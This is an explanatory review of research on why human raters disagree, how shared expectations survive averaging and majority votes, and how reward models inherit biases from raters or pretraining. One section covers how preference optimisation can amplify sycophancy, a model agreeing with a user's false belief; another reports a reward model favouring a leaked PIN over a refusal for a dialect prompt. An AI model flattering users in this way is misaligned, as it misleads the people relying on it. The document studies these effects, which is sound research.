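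Demographic groups differed little in how often they commented. Black raters averaged 9.4 comments, and the other four ethnic groups averaged between 8.0 and 8.5. Men averaged 8.8 and women 8.1. Individuals varied far more (a standard deviation of 12.4), so these gaps could easily be due to chance. The groups may still have noticed different things.

On average, women rated the harm to themselves at 0.98 and men at 0.77, while Black raters gave 1.09 and white raters 0.70. The difference in how women and men scored harm to themselves and to others hardly changed when Wang and colleagues removed 350 sexual or gender-related images, which suggests that it did not come mainly from women reacting more strongly to images of women. The result was similar for white and non-white raters after the researchers removed 200 images related to race or nationality.

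The overall pattern could still reverse for individual images. When a request contained a racial slur against Black people, every Black rater called the resulting image safe and every other rater called it unsafe.

### A real gap can explain very little

Demographic groups can differ in their average ratings even when demographics are almost useless for predicting an individual's rating. Suppose two groups of equal size rate an item, their averages are 0.3 apart, and all the ratings together have a standard deviation of 1. Each group's average is 0.15 from the overall average, so the variance between the groups is 0.15² = 0.0225. Group membership therefore explains about 2 per cent of the total variance, which is 1² = 1.

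If two groups of 1,000 raters differed by 0.3 standard deviations in their average rating, the gap would be almost seven times its standard error and so almost certainly real. But using a rater's group to predict their rating would reduce the typical error by only about 1 per cent. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random member of the higher-scoring group would give a higher rating than a random member of the other group only 58 per cent of the time.

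A gap this small can still matter if a developer acts only on extreme ratings. About 3.1 per cent of the higher-scoring group would rate the item at least two standard deviations above the overall average, compared with 1.5 per cent of the other group.

In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) used regression on ten real datasets to separate the effect of the text from that of "persona variables", meaning raters' demographics and, where available, their attitudes and behaviour. Persona variables explained between 0.5 and 10.6 per cent of the variation in ratings. By contrast, such variables explained 72 per cent of the variation in how people voted for president in an American election survey.

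The table lists five of the datasets. The last column, calculated from the others, shows roughly the share of disagreement over the same text that persona variables explain.

| Dataset | Persona variables | Text | Neither | Share of disagreement explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, *Annotators with Attitudes* | 4.5% | 56.6% | 38.9% | 10% |
| Toxicity, comments from three platforms | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% | 14% |
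| Offensiveness, Reddit comments | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% | 4% |
| Social acceptability, mostly US raters | 9.7% | 33.5% | 56.8% | 15% |
| Social acceptability, volunteers in 87 countries | 0.5% | 50.8% | 48.7% | 1% |

Even by the more generous measure in the last column, at least 85 per cent of the disagreement in these datasets comes from other sources. These may include careless answers, and experiences and beliefs that nobody asked about. The regression also assumes that each trait has the same effect on the ratings of every text, so it would miss a group that is stricter about some texts and more lenient about others, as Black raters were about the image with the slur.

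### Can a model predict a rater from a profile?

A neural network can learn such patterns because it can give a trait different effects on different texts. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, using 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what holds for a group on average holds for its members. Even if women rate images as more harmful on average, a particular woman may not rate them as more harmful than a particular man does.

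The basic model had a shared network that processed the comment and a separate final layer for each rater. A second version added a layer for each demographic group, such as women or people aged 25 to 34. A third had the same extra layers but assigned raters to groups at random. If demographics carried useful information, the second version should have outperformed both others.

Adding raters' real demographic groups to the model did not significantly improve its predictions of their labels. For women's labels, the F1 score was 62.23 with the basic model, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with random groups. For men's labels, the scores were 68.00, 67.66 and 67.63. No difference was statistically significant for gender, age, education or sexual orientation.

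The test was demanding because the basic model had already learned from each rater's own labels, and demographics had to improve on that. The test also used only one characteristic at a time, though Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that being a man, for example, may mean something different depending on a person's education.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, dealt with both problems. They trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict individual ratings in five datasets, including the 350 DICES conversations. Some versions received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), the rater's identification number, or both.

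Demographic profiles slightly improved the model's predictions of how raters it had seen in training would judge new texts. Raters' identification numbers helped much more, and adding the profiles to the numbers brought no further improvement. For raters the model had not seen in training, the profiles made almost no difference.

The researchers then traced the improvement from using the profile mainly to raters whose combination of characteristics was unique in the test data. There was no consistent improvement for raters with common profiles. If only one rater is a Latina in her early forties with a college degree, the description identifies her, and the model can learn her habits without learning anything about Latinas.

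This is strong evidence against using a demographic profile to stand in for a person, but weaker evidence that demographics have no effect. DICES has only 104 raters spread over many combinations of characteristics, so a model has few examples for learning how each group rates. Orlikowski and colleagues also point to a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues, in which demographics improved predictions and raters' identification numbers made them worse.

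Raters evidently have consistent views of their own, even though their traits reveal little about those views. Li and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 requests and asked it to predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its average error was 19.6 points out of 100. When they showed it the group's average ratings instead, the error was 25.4 points.

### A more optimistic result

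Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, argue that richer combinations of characteristics do help. Their rater profiles include education, politics, age, gender, race and sexuality, along with other characteristics such as income or the importance of religion. The model turns each profile into a list of numbers. During training, it moves two profiles closer together when the two raters gave a text the same label and further apart when they gave it different labels.

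In their main results, this method greatly outperformed a text-only model, but how much it helped depends on the encoder, the existing language model that turns each comment into numbers. The table shows F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1.

| Encoder | Hate speech, text only | Hate speech, with profiles | Toxicity, text only | Toxicity, with profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT (main results) | 0.415 | 0.725 | 0.486 | 0.645 |
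| BERT | 0.698 | 0.708 | 0.593 | 0.629 |
| RoBERTa | 0.702 | 0.710 | 0.613 | 0.645 |

With the other two encoders, the gain for hate speech shrinks from 0.31 to about 0.01, which is less than the typical variation between training runs. The gain for toxicity shrinks from 0.16 to 0.03–0.04. Most of the headline improvement therefore comes from an unusually poor text-only model. That model also learned from majority votes, while the others learned from individual labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the profiles.

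A model can use a detailed profile to recognize an individual rater instead of learning about groups, and this name-tag problem may account for some of what remains. The more characteristics a profile contains, the more likely it is to identify one person. Zhang and Çöltekin kept the texts in the training and test data separate, but not the raters. Of the 2,316 raters in their hate speech data, 2,315 appeared in training and 2,263 in the test, so at most one test rater was new. They did not test the model on new raters, which would have shown whether it had learned about groups.

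They also found that, in the hate speech data, raters with similar learned profiles had the same level of education about 2.6 times as often as chance would predict, and were the same race 1.2 times as often. They take this as a sign that education is more closely tied than race to how people judge. But the model builds each profile from these same characteristics, so people with the same education would tend to have similar profiles even if education had no effect on their labels.

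### Why a shared expectation would not show up

All these analyses measure how raters differ from one another. An expectation that every rater holds does not make raters differ, so it can't increase the share of variation that demographics explain. If every rater had the same *b* in the label equation, Hu and Collier's regression would attribute its effect to the text.

Suppose half of a set of comments are in a stigmatised dialect, and every rater scores those comments 2 points higher because of it. This adds 2² × ½ × ½ = 1 to the variance between comments and nothing to the variance between raters. The raters' demographics could therefore explain none of their disagreement, even though half of the labels were 2 points too high. Something similar happened in Chicago, where both Black and white residents reported more disorder as the Black share of a neighbourhood rose.

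The image ratings may show such a shared shift. All five ethnic groups, and both men and women, rated the images as more harmful to others than to themselves, by an average of 0.14 to 0.39 points. Among individual raters, 79 per cent gave higher average scores for harm to others and 11 per cent gave lower ones. If the "others" were people like the raters, the two averages should have matched, so the raters as a whole overestimated how much the images would bother people.

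The raters may not have been mistaken, however. The instructions asked how harmful "any other people" would find the image, and a rater could reasonably have thought of a child or a survivor of violence. Comparing demographic groups can't show whether the raters were right, because every group's ratings moved in the same direction. Researchers would need to ask the people the raters had in mind.

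## Why does averaging over many raters not remove a shared expectation?

Averaging works when raters' errors point in different directions. If *n* raters score the same item, the label equation for their average is:

average R = a·x + b·s + average t + average e

The noise shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, because raters' upward and downward errors offset each other. The average threshold settles at the typical rater's level. But *b·s* is the same for every rater, so all of it stays in the average.

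Suppose a street deserves a 3, its neighbourhood's reputation adds 0.25 to every score, and individual scores scatter around 3.25 with a standard deviation of 0.5. For panels of n raters, the standard error is 0.5/√n, which measures how much the average varies from one panel to another.

| Raters | Shared shift | Standard error | Range of 95% of panel averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.76 to 3.74 |
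| 100 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 3.15 to 3.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.005 | 3.24 to 3.26 |

The correct score is well within the range for four raters but outside it for 100, so a larger panel makes the wrong answer look more certain. The result would be the same if half the raters added 0.5 and the other half added nothing. Recruiting more people could not then change the shift unless it also changed the mix of raters.

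### Majority votes and agreement

The usual argument for majority voting is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters judge independently and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes more accurate as the panel grows. By the same arithmetic, a larger panel makes the majority less accurate when each voter is wrong more often than not. If a bad reputation makes each rater call a tidy street disordered 60 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong 65 per cent of the time with three raters, 85 per cent with 25 and 98 per cent with 101.

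Developers often use agreement between raters as a check on quality, but a shared error increases agreement. Two of these raters would give the tidy street the same label 52 per cent of the time. If the reputation were bad enough to mislead 90 per cent of raters, two raters would agree 82 per cent of the time. Statistics that correct for chance agreement have the same weakness. In the earlier example, raters added 2 points for dialect. If real differences between comments and scatter between raters each have a variance of 1, those points raise the share of variance between comments from a half to two-thirds, so the ratings look more reliable.

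Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors among AI judges. Nine language models from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. The correct answer was the majority label of 100 people. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1 per cent of those, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent. Kohli summarised the overlap with a formula from survey statistics:

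effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

By a similar calculation, ten human labels were equivalent to four to six independent ones. But the human majority was also the standard of correctness, so a mistake that most people made would have counted as the right answer. The result therefore does not show that people share fewer errors in general.

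### Models that weight raters by consensus

In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a method that gives more weight to better raters without knowing the correct labels. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls it a workhorse of crowdsourcing. A typical version starts with the majority label for each item, then estimates how often each rater gives each answer when the provisional label is, say, "disordered". It recalculates the labels, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the labels stop changing. The method relies on the assumption that raters' answers are independent once the true label is fixed, so two raters should not tend to make the same mistake on the same item.

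A shared expectation breaks that assumption. In this invented example, four of five raters let a neighbourhood's reputation sway them and the fifth does not:

| Streets | Number | Four raters' label | Fifth rater's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disordered | 40 | Disordered | Disordered |
| Tidy, in the stigmatised neighbourhood | 20 | Disordered | Tidy |
| Tidy, elsewhere | 40 | Tidy | Tidy |

The majority calls 60 streets disordered, so the fifth rater seems to have missed 20 of them. *CROWDLAB* (2022) describes a common way of scoring raters with this method, by averaging each rater's estimated accuracy over the possible labels. The four raters would score 100 per cent and the fifth 83 per cent. If their answers were compared with the true labels, the scores would be the other way round. Repeating the steps doesn't help, because the wrong labels match the four raters' answers perfectly.

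Dawid and Skene's method can correct some errors that raters share. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 12 raters, two of them adversarial, who were all worse at recognising items that belonged to a category than items that did not. With three labels per item, the method recovered 88.1 per cent of the true labels, compared with 79.4 per cent for majority voting. It could estimate each rater's tendency and adjust for it because the simulated raters made their mistakes at random on different items, whereas a social cue leads raters to make the same mistake on the same items.

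With Kohli's nine AI judges, Dawid and Skene's method was less accurate than majority voting on the sentence pairs described above (70.7 against 72.0 per cent) but slightly more accurate on another dataset (89.5 against 88.7 per cent).

The method also hides real disagreement, because it treats disagreement as error. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, applied it to the 350 chatbot conversations in DICES, where raters had often disagreed about safety. It assigned a probability above 0.99 to one label for 98 per cent of the conversations. Kohli points out that this doesn't prove the labels wrong, since the study compared them with the raters' original split, not with an independent record of what was safe.

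### From a split vote to a trained model

For reward models, raters choose between two answers, and the share who choose each answer serves as the average. Suppose 70 per cent of raters each choose answer A over answer B with probability 0.8, and the other 30 per cent with probability 0.3. A then wins 65 per cent of comparisons (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65).

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which links the chance that A wins to the difference between the two answers' rewards, *r*:

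P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Solving for the difference gives r_A − r_B = ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62. If each group had its own reward model, the difference would be 1.39 for the larger group and −0.85 for the smaller one, so 0.62 matches neither group's difference.

Developers then train a language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from the model they started with, called the base model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the standard formula for the ideal result, in which the policy is the probability that the trained model gives each answer:

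policy(answer) ∝ base policy(answer) × exp(β × reward(answer))

β sets how strongly training favours high rewards. If the base model is equally likely to give A or B, a β of 5 multiplies the odds of A by e^(5 × 0.62), or about 22, so the trained model gives A about 96 per cent of the time. The table also shows a nearly even vote, which a slight shared expectation might produce when two answers are equally good.

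| β | Share of A when raters split 65–35 | Share of A when raters split 53–47 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 53% |
| 2 | 78% | 56% |
| 5 | 96% | 65% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 77% |

With a β of 1, the model reproduces the raters' split. Larger values exaggerate it, whether the majority is right or shares a mistake. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers also replace the raters' choices with a majority vote before fitting the reward model, which discards the difference between a 53–47 split and a 95–5 split.

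### The voting rule inside a reward model

With more than two answers, the reward model also has to rank them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied choices that depend on "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They proved that the model then ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting score equal to an answer's average chance of beating the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly at random and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

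Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. Adding up the shares instead of averaging them gives the same order:

| Answer | Share who prefer it to each rival | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 over B, 0.6 over C | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 over A, 1.0 over C | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 over A, 0 over B | 0.4 |

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these shares ranks B first, with a reward about 0.31 higher than A's, although 60 per cent of raters prefer A to either rival. If the model being trained starts out equally likely to give A or B, and β is 5, it would end up giving B about 82 per cent of the time and A about 18 per cent.

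A loses because of C, which every rater ranks just below B. Without C, A would win by 60 to 40. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the number of variants in the data can affect which answer gets the highest reward. In its favour, the Borda count tends to choose answers that few people strongly oppose.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) found that reward models can conflict with majority preferences even when every pair receives the same number of comparisons. However, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that reward learning follows pairwise majorities if a single rater labels each comparison. The Borda result concerns unlimited data, in which many raters judge each pair.

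Choices between answers also reveal little about how much the outcome matters to each rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly well off and prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. The reward model learns to leave the grant out, although mentioning it would slightly inconvenience most users and greatly help a few. If one answer relied on a stereotype that most raters barely noticed but that seriously harmed a minority, the votes would likewise not show how serious the harm was.

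The raters in these examples want different things, so none of this depends on a shared expectation. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if hidden context only adds random variation that is independent and has the same distribution for every answer, the reward model ranks answers by the average value that raters place on them. In the label equation, that average is *a·x + b·s* plus a constant. The effect of the cue therefore remains even when preference learning combines raters' views as intended.

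### When optimisation makes a bias worse

Training doesn't amplify every flaw in the raters' preferences. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it does, using sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user's false belief. Let *g* be 1 if an answer agrees with the belief and 0 if it doesn't. Under the policy formula, training changes the frequency of agreement by:

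change = covariance of *g* and exp(β × reward) ÷ average of exp(β × reward)

Both the covariance and the average are calculated over the base model's answers. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(β × reward) than the others. The change is small if the base model almost always or almost never agrees, because its answers then vary little in whether they agree.

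When β is small, it is enough to compare the two groups' average rewards. When β is large, a few answers with very high rewards can decide the outcome. Suppose half the base model's answers correct the user and all have a reward of 1. The other half agree with the user, and 90 per cent of these have a reward of 0.5 while 10 per cent have a reward of 2, for an average of 0.65. With a β of 1, training reduces agreement from 50 to 45 per cent. With a β of 5, the few answers with a reward of 2 raise agreement to 94 per cent, an increase that comparing average rewards would not predict.

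Shapira and colleagues then traced the reward gap to the raters. They took pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer, converted the share of raters who chose agreement into log-odds, and averaged these over the pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the choices exactly, agreeing answers have the higher average reward whenever the average log-odds are positive. If it fits only roughly, the average log-odds have to exceed a margin that grows with the misfit. The average can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most pairs, because a strong preference for correction in a few pairs can outweigh a slight preference for agreement in many.

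To test the theory, the researchers used questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Publicly available reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then generated several new answers per question and kept the one with the highest reward. As they chose from more answers, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. Optimisation can therefore increase or reduce a bias, depending on which answers receive the higher reward.

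The covariance formula applies to any behaviour, including describing a stigmatised neighbourhood as dangerous, but the experiments covered only sycophancy. The theory also assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that some of a reward model's leanings come from the language model on which developers build it, rather than from raters.

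### Could working conditions shift many raters at once?

Sharing a workplace may also shift raters' judgments in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that long exposure to distressing material, combined with high workloads and little support, could make raters favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. The paper cites evidence of psychological strain among content moderators and people who label harmful material, but no direct evidence that strain changes which chatbot answers raters prefer.

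Its calculation shows how such a shift would remain after averaging. If 20 per cent of judgments come from strained raters, and strain raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points, the overall share of comforting answers rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 percentage points, even if raters judge independently. This would turn an even split into the 53–47 split in the table above, with a reward gap of 0.12.

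Correlation between raters is a separate problem because it makes the 3-point shift harder to measure precisely, though it doesn't change the shift's size. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and their judgments within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. All these figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation among the raters who supply preference data.

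The paper makes five predictions:

- Raters' preference for validating answers should grow with their total exposure to distressing material.
- The trained model's validating style should be strongest for questions about trauma or loneliness and weakest for neutral questions.
- Models whose raters worked under different conditions should differ most on questions about distress.
- Affected models should spend more of their answers on validation and less on redirecting the user towards practical help.
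- When a message could call for either a safety refusal or emotional support, affected models should offer support more often.

The last four concern the behaviour of finished models, so outsiders could look for the predicted patterns. However, a company could produce much the same results by deliberately training its chatbot to be warm towards distressed users. The proposed pilot study would compare three versions of an open model, Tulu 3 8B, but GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for that model's training. So the pilot could show whether the measures of validating style work, but not whether strain affects human raters.

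Checking the first prediction would be the most direct test, but it requires companies' records of what each rater saw and chose over time. Even then, raters who see more distressing material may also receive different questions to judge. An experiment could avoid this by randomly assigning raters to distressing or neutral work and then giving everyone the same pairs of answers, but it would need ethical review because the distressing material could harm raters.

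## Do reward models take their biases from raters or from pretraining?

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model, called the base model, on raters' choices. During pretraining, the base model learned to predict the next word across a huge amount of text. Most base models have also gone through instruction tuning, in which they learn from example conversations how to respond to requests. If the finished reward model favours a dialect or a group, the bias could come from the raters' choices or from something the base model had already learned.

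Experiments can separate the influence of raters from that of pretraining by varying one and holding the other fixed. If two base models learn from the same rater choices and still score answers differently, the difference comes from the base models. Training the same base model on two different sets of choices shows how the choices affect its scores. Neither experiment would reveal an expectation that all the base models and all the raters share.

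### Reward models and African American English

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on AAE and mainstream American English. They used RewardBench, a standard test that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer, and removed examples containing computer code, which left 1,843. A program then translated the prompts and answers into AAE, using ten rules that change grammar and ten that change spelling to show pronunciation. A reward model is accurate if it scores the better answer higher.

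All 17 models were less accurate on the AAE versions, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. The average drop was 4 percentage points, or about 74 of the 1,843 examples. One model correctly favoured a refusal when a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English. When the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the same model scored the answer "1234" above the refusal.

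Poor translation may explain some of the drop. AAE speakers had checked the rules, but they rated the naturalness of text translated with the pronunciation rules at only 3.01 out of 5. The correct answer to "Divide 45 by 9" became "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", which is hard to follow in any dialect, and one model scored the wrong answer, 22.5, higher.

Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of the same text in the two dialects, using the machine translations and 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly tweets in AAE with a mainstream equivalent. The table gives the gaps in standard deviations, and a plus sign means the mainstream version scored higher.

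| Source of the AAE text | Models scoring mainstream English higher | Average gap | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | 17 of 17 | +0.68 | +0.44 to +1.03 |
| Human writers | 6 of 17 | −0.07 | −0.65 to +0.34 |

Eleven models scored AAE higher on the human-written pairs, nine of them significantly. The claim that reward models in general penalise AAE therefore rests on machine-translated text. The human-written pairs don't settle the question either, because they had no prompts and mostly came from social media, unlike the text that reward models normally score. They also weren't labelled with better and worse answers, so the researchers couldn't use them to check the drop in accuracy.

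When prompts were in AAE, all 17 models scored mainstream replies above AAE replies. This result again depends on the machine translations, and it isn't clear that users would object to the preference. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

Later evidence also suggests that the direction of the bias varies. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found a significant average gap between the dialects in eight of ten reward models, but every model favoured mainstream English on some kinds of task and AAE on others. In one family of reward models, the average gap was 0.41 in favour of mainstream English with the base version of Llama 8B and 0.19 in favour of AAE with the instruction-tuned version. Pretraining alone therefore does not determine the dialect gap.

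Raters probably didn't teach the models much about AAE directly, because they rarely saw any. Mire and colleagues used a dialect classifier to estimate how closely the reward models' public training data resembled AAE, on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages were between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.39 for human-written AAE texts. With so few examples, a reward model has to score AAE using what it learned from other text, and it may treat an unfamiliar spelling as a mistake.

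### Reward models and survey groups

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, asked whose opinions reward models resemble. The study used 493 questions from American opinion surveys, with answers from 60 demographic groups. Each of seven reward models scored every possible answer to a question, and Elle converted the scores into shares that add up to 100 per cent. For a question with *N* answers in order, such as from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", the match between a model and a group is:

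alignment = 1 − distance ÷ (N − 1)

The distance is the share of answers that would have to move to turn one set into the other, multiplied by the number of steps they move. Suppose a group's answers to a four-option question split 50, 30, 10 and 10 per cent, and the model's split 10, 10, 30 and 50. The distance is 1.4 steps, so the alignment is 1 − 1.4/3 = 0.53. Elle averaged this figure over all the questions.

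How well a model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. In a second dataset, which used a different distance measure, alignment with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, tended to be similar across models. The average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. On average, the models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

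The models largely agreed in how they ranked income groups (a rank correlation of 0.91) and political parties (0.83), but much less for ethnic groups (0.30) and US citizenship (0.05). Citizenship has only two groups to rank, so seven models produce a correlation of 0.05 if five match one group better and two match the other. The low correlation for ethnic groups makes the study weak evidence that reward models share a racial leaning.

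The measure itself could also produce some of the consistency. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, warn that with this kind of score, spread-out predictions tend to match groups with spread-out answers, even if the model doesn't reflect their views any better. A model that gives each of four answers 25 per cent would have an alignment of 0.77 with the group above, but only 0.53 with a group that splits 90, 10, 0 and 0. Elle found that groups with more extreme political ideologies ranked low, as they would if the models' scores were spread fairly evenly across the answers.

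Elle then tried to shift the models towards particular groups by adding a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a question and answer about the person's identity. The effects were very small (0.06 to 0.15 on a standardised scale), and most models matched a group better without the added text. In a separate test of stereotypes on five of the models, these prompts made two models more likely to favour stereotyped sentences and one model less likely to.

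Elle collected most of the data in late 2024, but newer reward models also respond to social cues. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested one of these, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, by having it score identical answers to prompts that differed only in a demographic detail. The scores were higher on average when the prompt described someone white or male. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that leading open models avoid stereotypes about race and religion but favour those about gender and occupation. The models that avoided stereotypes most strongly sometimes preferred an irrelevant answer to a coherent one that contained a stereotype.

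These studies show that reward models have biases, but not where the biases come from. The seven models may rank groups similarly because they had similar pretraining text, because they had similar raters, or because of how Elle measured alignment.

### The same preferences on different base models

Christian and colleagues tested the influence of pretraining more directly. They asked ten leading reward models to score single words as answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Some words concerned individual goals (agency), such as "freedom" and "success", and others concerned relationships (communion), such as "love" and "family". Reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than reward models built on Google's Gemma did. When the prompts asked for the *worst* thing, the pattern reversed.

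One developer trained two of the reward models on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the one built on Llama gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to these words, including models without instruction tuning. The difference appeared in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models and generally grew with model size.

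They then trained their own reward models on small versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical settings and data. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, levelled off about a third of the way through and never closed. In further runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset, more data reduced the gap. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to largely remove it, and the choice of dataset made little difference.

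Two other results suggest that 100,000 pairs may not always be enough. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than the Gemma one, and it still differed from the Llama model at the largest amount of data. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models also still differed greatly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. That team used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its leanings.

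Pretraining can therefore affect a reward model's values even after a lot of preference training. But preferring "freedom" to "love" is different from having expectations about a group of people, and the experiments don't show that beliefs about dialects or neighbourhoods last as long. The experiments also used one-word answers, which are very different from what reward models usually score.

If a reward model and the model it trains share a leaning from pretraining, that leaning can count twice, because the formula for the trained policy combines the reward with the model's original probabilities. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a related effect, in which reward models ranked text from their own base model or its family higher than other reward models did, even when the researchers separated the reward models by training data.

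### Different base models that end up alike

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*. They added short identity statements, such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man.", to two copies of the same answer and recorded which copy a reward model chose. An unbiased model would choose each about half the time.

The researchers trained reward models on Reddit comments, using upvotes to indicate which comments people preferred. One model, built on Llama 2 7B and trained on legal advice, chose "I am a woman." over "I am a man." in 90 per cent of cases and "I am black." over "I am white." in 79 per cent. When the researchers added "I am a woman." only to the worse of two answers, the model's accuracy fell by 18 percentage points.

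Before this training, the base models had different biases. For example, Flan-T5-Large strongly favoured "white" over "Hispanic", while Falcon-7B did the opposite. After training on the Reddit comments, they all favoured the statements from women and, less consistently, from Black people. After training on an Anthropic dataset whose answers came from a language model, they generally preferred no statement of identity, and usually favoured "white" over "black". The direction of the racial bias therefore depended on the dataset, which is strong evidence that preference data can override a base model's biases.

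This doesn't show that Reddit users valued women's advice more. They may have upvoted comments that drew on personal experience, and a comment that starts "I am a woman" resembles those. That could explain why comments that stated an identity did better than comments that didn't, but not why women's statements did better than men's. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also links biases to training data, though for style rather than identity. Models in its tests favoured the more structured answer in 89.5 per cent of cases.

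The Reddit datasets made the base models agree more closely with only about 10,000 pairs each, whereas Christian and colleagues needed about ten times as many. One possible reason is that preference data mainly change a model's leanings on the topics they cover. People on Reddit often describe themselves when they give advice, but few preference pairs bear on whether freedom is better than love, so a reward model may keep its base model's leaning on that question. Christian and colleagues also trained only a small set of added parameters, which may have preserved more of the base model's leanings.

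If this is right, raters' shared expectations should matter most for subjects that come up often in preference data, and pretraining should matter most for rare ones, such as AAE. Nobody has tested this directly, but researchers could add different amounts of AAE to the same preference dataset and train several base models on each version.

Some reward model biases that seem to come from pretraining may instead come from instruction tuning, in which a model is fine-tuned on example answers written by people or other models. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through training and found that this stage generally set their values, while later training on preferences rarely changed them. These were language models rather than reward models, but reward models often start from a model that has already been instruction-tuned.

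### The Ghost Annotator

Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, argue that one mismatch between models and raters probably comes from pretraining. They had four small and medium-sized Llama and Qwen models label harmful content, and looked at "ghost predictions", labels that none of an item's human raters had chosen. They used three numbers to summarise how unusual a model's ghost predictions were, similarly summarised how far each rater's labels departed from the model's, and compared the two.

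The researchers then calculated the share of each demographic group that was among the quarter of raters most similar to the model. If group membership made no difference, this share would be about 25 per cent. When they based the models' summaries on three other datasets, the share was lowest among the ten groups for men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa, at 21 to 22 per cent, and highest for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania, at 28 to 29 per cent.

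The young African men were also the largest group in the rater pool, with 169 members, so Lai and colleagues conclude that a shortage of such raters can't explain the mismatch. Because the figures were almost identical for models from different companies, they suggest that the cause is pretraining text that under-represents African views of what is offensive.

The size of the group doesn't support that conclusion, because these people rated a dataset that the researchers used for testing. Their number doesn't show who supplied the preferences or example answers that the models' developers used. All four models had also been instruction-tuned, so the study can't separate the effects of that tuning from those of pretraining. The researchers present pretraining as a hypothesis.

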